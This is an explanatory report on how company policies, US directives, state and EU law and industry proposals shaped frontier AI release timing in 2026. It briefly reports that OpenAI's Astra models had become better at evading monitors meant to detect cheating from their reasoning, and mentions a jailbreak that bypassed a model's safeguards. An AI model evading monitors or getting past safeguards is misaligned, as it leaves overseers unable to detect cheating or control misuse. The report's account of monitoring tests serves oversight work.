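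Under its 2025 clause on rivals, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause applies the idea of marginal risk to OpenAI's own safeguards. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI made the announcement, but they have to trust it on the other conditions.

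When several developers have such clauses, one careless release could loosen the requirements of all the others and weaken protection across the industry. Suppose a company with weak safeguards releases a model that is very good at hacking. Without breaking their promises, OpenAI could then adjust its requirements, and Meta could conclude that its own model no longer makes anything new possible.

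OpenAI tightened its rules in autumn 2026, mostly for the period before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes models harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. It said it was still writing a framework to codify the practice.

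OpenAI introduced safety reviews in November. During training and before deployment, it also tests how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes from its reasoning and actions. A model is easier to supervise if it writes down its intention to cheat. The tests address a known weakness of the Astra models, which had become better at evading such monitors.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

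Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that those safeguards were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than it could follow the necessary safety procedures.

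Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would no longer pause or delay models that outgrew its safety measures, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also thinks that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, every frontier developer should be able to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing its weights and prevent even its own chief executive from misusing its models, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

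Anthropic says it gave up the promise because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the temptation in the two-firm example. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

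Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such commitments if Anthropic can't keep them.

An Effective Altruism Forum post, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change. Its writer, who had pushed for the new policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise the old one, which warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied under the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it.

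The old document allowed revision, so Anthropic did not violate it by changing it. But people outside the company had relied on what its staff told them, including some who might otherwise have opposed its work or declined to join it. The published promise still had some value because anyone could compare the old wording with the new and see what Anthropic had removed.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It used that freedom in November, when it postponed training and held back some releases. OpenAI delayed Astra in August under a framework that, according to Axios, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A developer can pause without having promised to, but outsiders have grounds for complaint only if it promised to pause and didn't.

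### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to Anthropic's policy keeps a smaller promise to delay, which depends on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
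| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, probably because of automated research. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), relaying Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might be approaching this threshold. On 10 November it told them to treat the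 threshold as met, though this did not mean its models could improve themselves without people.

If the report is right, the appendix now applies to models Anthropic is building. But neither promise to delay seems to apply to the most likely situation at the end of 2026, in which Anthropic has several close rivals with uneven safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", as Freedom Bunker reports. So Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor was close. To have strong evidence that every competitor is safe, it would need information that those companies keep private.

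Anthropic's policy puts more weight on disclosure. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model only its staff use, it has up to 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks other companies already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

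Anthropic must also have outside reviewers examine its report on a highly capable model if the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their criticism. Anthropic does not yet require the review to finish before its board sees the report, so a critical review could embarrass the company without stopping a release.

Anthropic also sets public safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed one on 6 October, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system meant to find at least as many ways around its biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. A goal like this can speed up safety work, but missing it would not delay a model's release.

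### Requests and orders in Washington

In 2026 the US government influenced releases in four ways, only one of which legally forced a company to act.

| Instrument | Example | Did it bind the developer? | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Review of models before release, June | No, companies take part voluntarily | Length of the review still unclear in August |
| Export-control directive | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Yes | Fable 5 unavailable until 1 July |
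| Official request | GPT-5.6, June | No | A small group of partners first, general release later |
| Accord | Six technology companies, 29 September | No | No date set for any model |

President Trump's June executive order directed the administration to organise voluntary pre-release reviews of frontier models. In early August, officials briefed selected companies on a framework. Axios reports that companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would examine the models, or what would count as a sufficient national risk. Developers therefore could not plan release dates around the reviews.

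The government could act much faster through export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Amazon reportedly then found a jailbreak that bypassed the model's safeguards against searching for software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the government barred people who were not US citizens from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by citizenship, so it cut off everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026).

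Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was "narrow" and gave attackers no more help than other public models did. But it worked with the government on a system to detect and block such jailbreak attempts. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity.

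The order led to the repair of a weakness in less than three weeks. But Americans also lost access to the model, although the order did not cover them, and the order followed no public standard from which Anthropic could have known in advance which jailbreaks were serious enough to prompt one. Anthropic later asked for a shared industry framework for rating jailbreaks.

On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to delay the wider release. OpenAI complied but called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. As far as the public accounts show, OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. But the request was probably harder to refuse because an order had shut down a competitor's newest model two weeks earlier.

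The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, was voluntary too. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, and described it as "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* (2026). It relies on self-regulation, with four layers of oversight. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's earlier promise to admit outside evaluators. Such steps could make a developer's claims about a delay easier to check, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

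### State and European law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and to report critical incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei describes these as transparency laws and says Anthropic supported them because the risks had not been clear enough to justify stricter rules.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before or when it makes the model available. The developer does not have to wait for an official to read the report, so the requirement causes no delay if the report is ready in time. The law has no exemption for open weights. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

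The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers without requiring a licence or a fixed waiting period. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model against theft. These provisions came into force in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, including by ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

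The EU AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties if their weights are public. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, so the exemption helps developers of small open models much more than developers of the largest ones. The Commission can order a model's withdrawal, but this has little effect once the weights are published, because existing copies stay in use. A regulator worried about an open model therefore has to act before publication, and neither California nor the EU requires it to do so.

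### Has regulation delayed models in Europe?

Developers sometimes release a model in the United States first and blame European rules for the later release in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, tested this explanation on 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and UK with those in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or missing release.

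Companies released most models on time. They delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, for a total of 68 cases.

| Most likely primary cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 56 | 82% |
| Other causes, such as too little computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product | 9 | 13% |
| Remaining cases | 3 | 4% |

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially for training on personal data, and it affected image, audio and video functions more than text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, though their data ended before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The UK and EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The researchers think this was because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain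 how it applied to language models.

GovAI calls its 82% figure tentative, and the report has not been formally peer reviewed. A company short of hardware may prefer to blame a regulator, and public sources would then repeat its explanation. Regulation may also be only one of several causes in a case the study counts as regulatory.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from the strongest model. The one exception in the data was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late while the model was ranked highest. Programmers there could still use it through the API from the first day. Meta delayed or withheld releases most often, about 26% of the time in the EU and 15% in the UK.

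The researchers found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that skipped Europe or arrived there late. They suggest that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle, and the directive on Fable 5 supports that suggestion. The study compares Europe only with the United States, so a model that a developer withholds everywhere, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, does not count as a European delay.

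### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that US law treat frontier models like aircraft, requiring tests and letting the government block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. On 30 November he extended the proposal to cover the period before release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for regulation.

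| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training, internal use and release, and disclosure of serious incidents | Adds a step at each stage |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or an approved outside organisation | Authorities could stop training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts with nearly the same access as employees | None directly |
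| A speed limit on self-improvement | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve its successors | A fixed wait, which an agency could extend |
| Pacing | Safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities | A wait for as long as the developer falls short |

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Developers would remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they had followed the rules. His principles would also cover models before outsiders can use them, which existing law mostly does not. The Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do damage long before it is available to outsiders.

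Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, supports most of the list but doubts that it would bind an unwilling company. He argues that a developer could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Anthropic has written one framework for SB 53 and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it treats as the real one. Anthropic says it separates them to keep its own policy focused on the most severe risks. Mowshowitz's objection still applies to audits and tests, since the leading developers already test their models and the law would add something only if a bad result had consequences.

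Other critics want more than a slower pace. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would avoid arguments about how long to delay a release, but somebody would still have to decide which models it covers.

### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on limits to the models they build and not cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (2026) reports that he did not name a first limit or a date. Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

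Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, the measure of text prediction that the Brown students used for their copy of GPT-2. A model's perplexity is 1/p, where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct next token. A model that averages one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better one that averages one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers could agree, for example, that nobody would train a model that scores below 8 on a chosen text until the milestone was met.

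A number like this is easier to check than a general promise to be careful, and developers can measure it during training, before anyone uses the model. But it reflects only part of what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same weights, and so the same perplexity. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions would have to cover these gains. Developers would also need a test text that none of them had trained on, and a way to compare models that divide text into tokens differently.

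Competitors that agree to hold back products may break competition law, even if their purpose is safety. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

### Incumbents, regulators and China

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted this accusation in June.

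Anthropic's June proposal would exempt small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would still apply to a serious challenger just as it became able to compete with Anthropic, and it would have fewer lawyers and evaluators to deal with them. The objection that the rules would burden smaller rivals is therefore weak for a start-up like Argil but stronger for the next frontier developer. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by paying for the tests and setting deadlines for the officials who review them.

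Le Pogam also objected that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This is not quite fair, because Amodei's June essay limits the blocking power to four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though it leaves those protections to be worked out. The Fable 5 directive shows that the government can already block a model without a new law. A statute with public criteria and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than the present mixture of requests and directives does.

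One objection to an American speed limit is that Chinese developers would not have to obey it. Amodei estimates that the American lead is six to 12 months. If a 90-day wait lengthened every American model generation by 90 days, and Chinese developers did not wait, that lead would be gone after two to four generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, because work with older models could continue during the wait. Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft and distillation of American models. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, so he finds the objection even weaker.

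Those measures might gain time, but they give China no reason to slow down too. Amodei also wants a safety agreement with Beijing, and welcomed the hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps after an accident, but it does not let either country check whether the other is slowing down.

People inside the companies disagree about whether coordination can work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) describes comments by people who signed the July letter calling for coordination. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the mechanism voluntarily before the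 government stepped in.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals. Democrats had won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections, and some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. But Trump still opposed broad restrictions, and overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both houses. Developers could therefore expect their own promises to be the main limit on when they release a model at the start of 2027.
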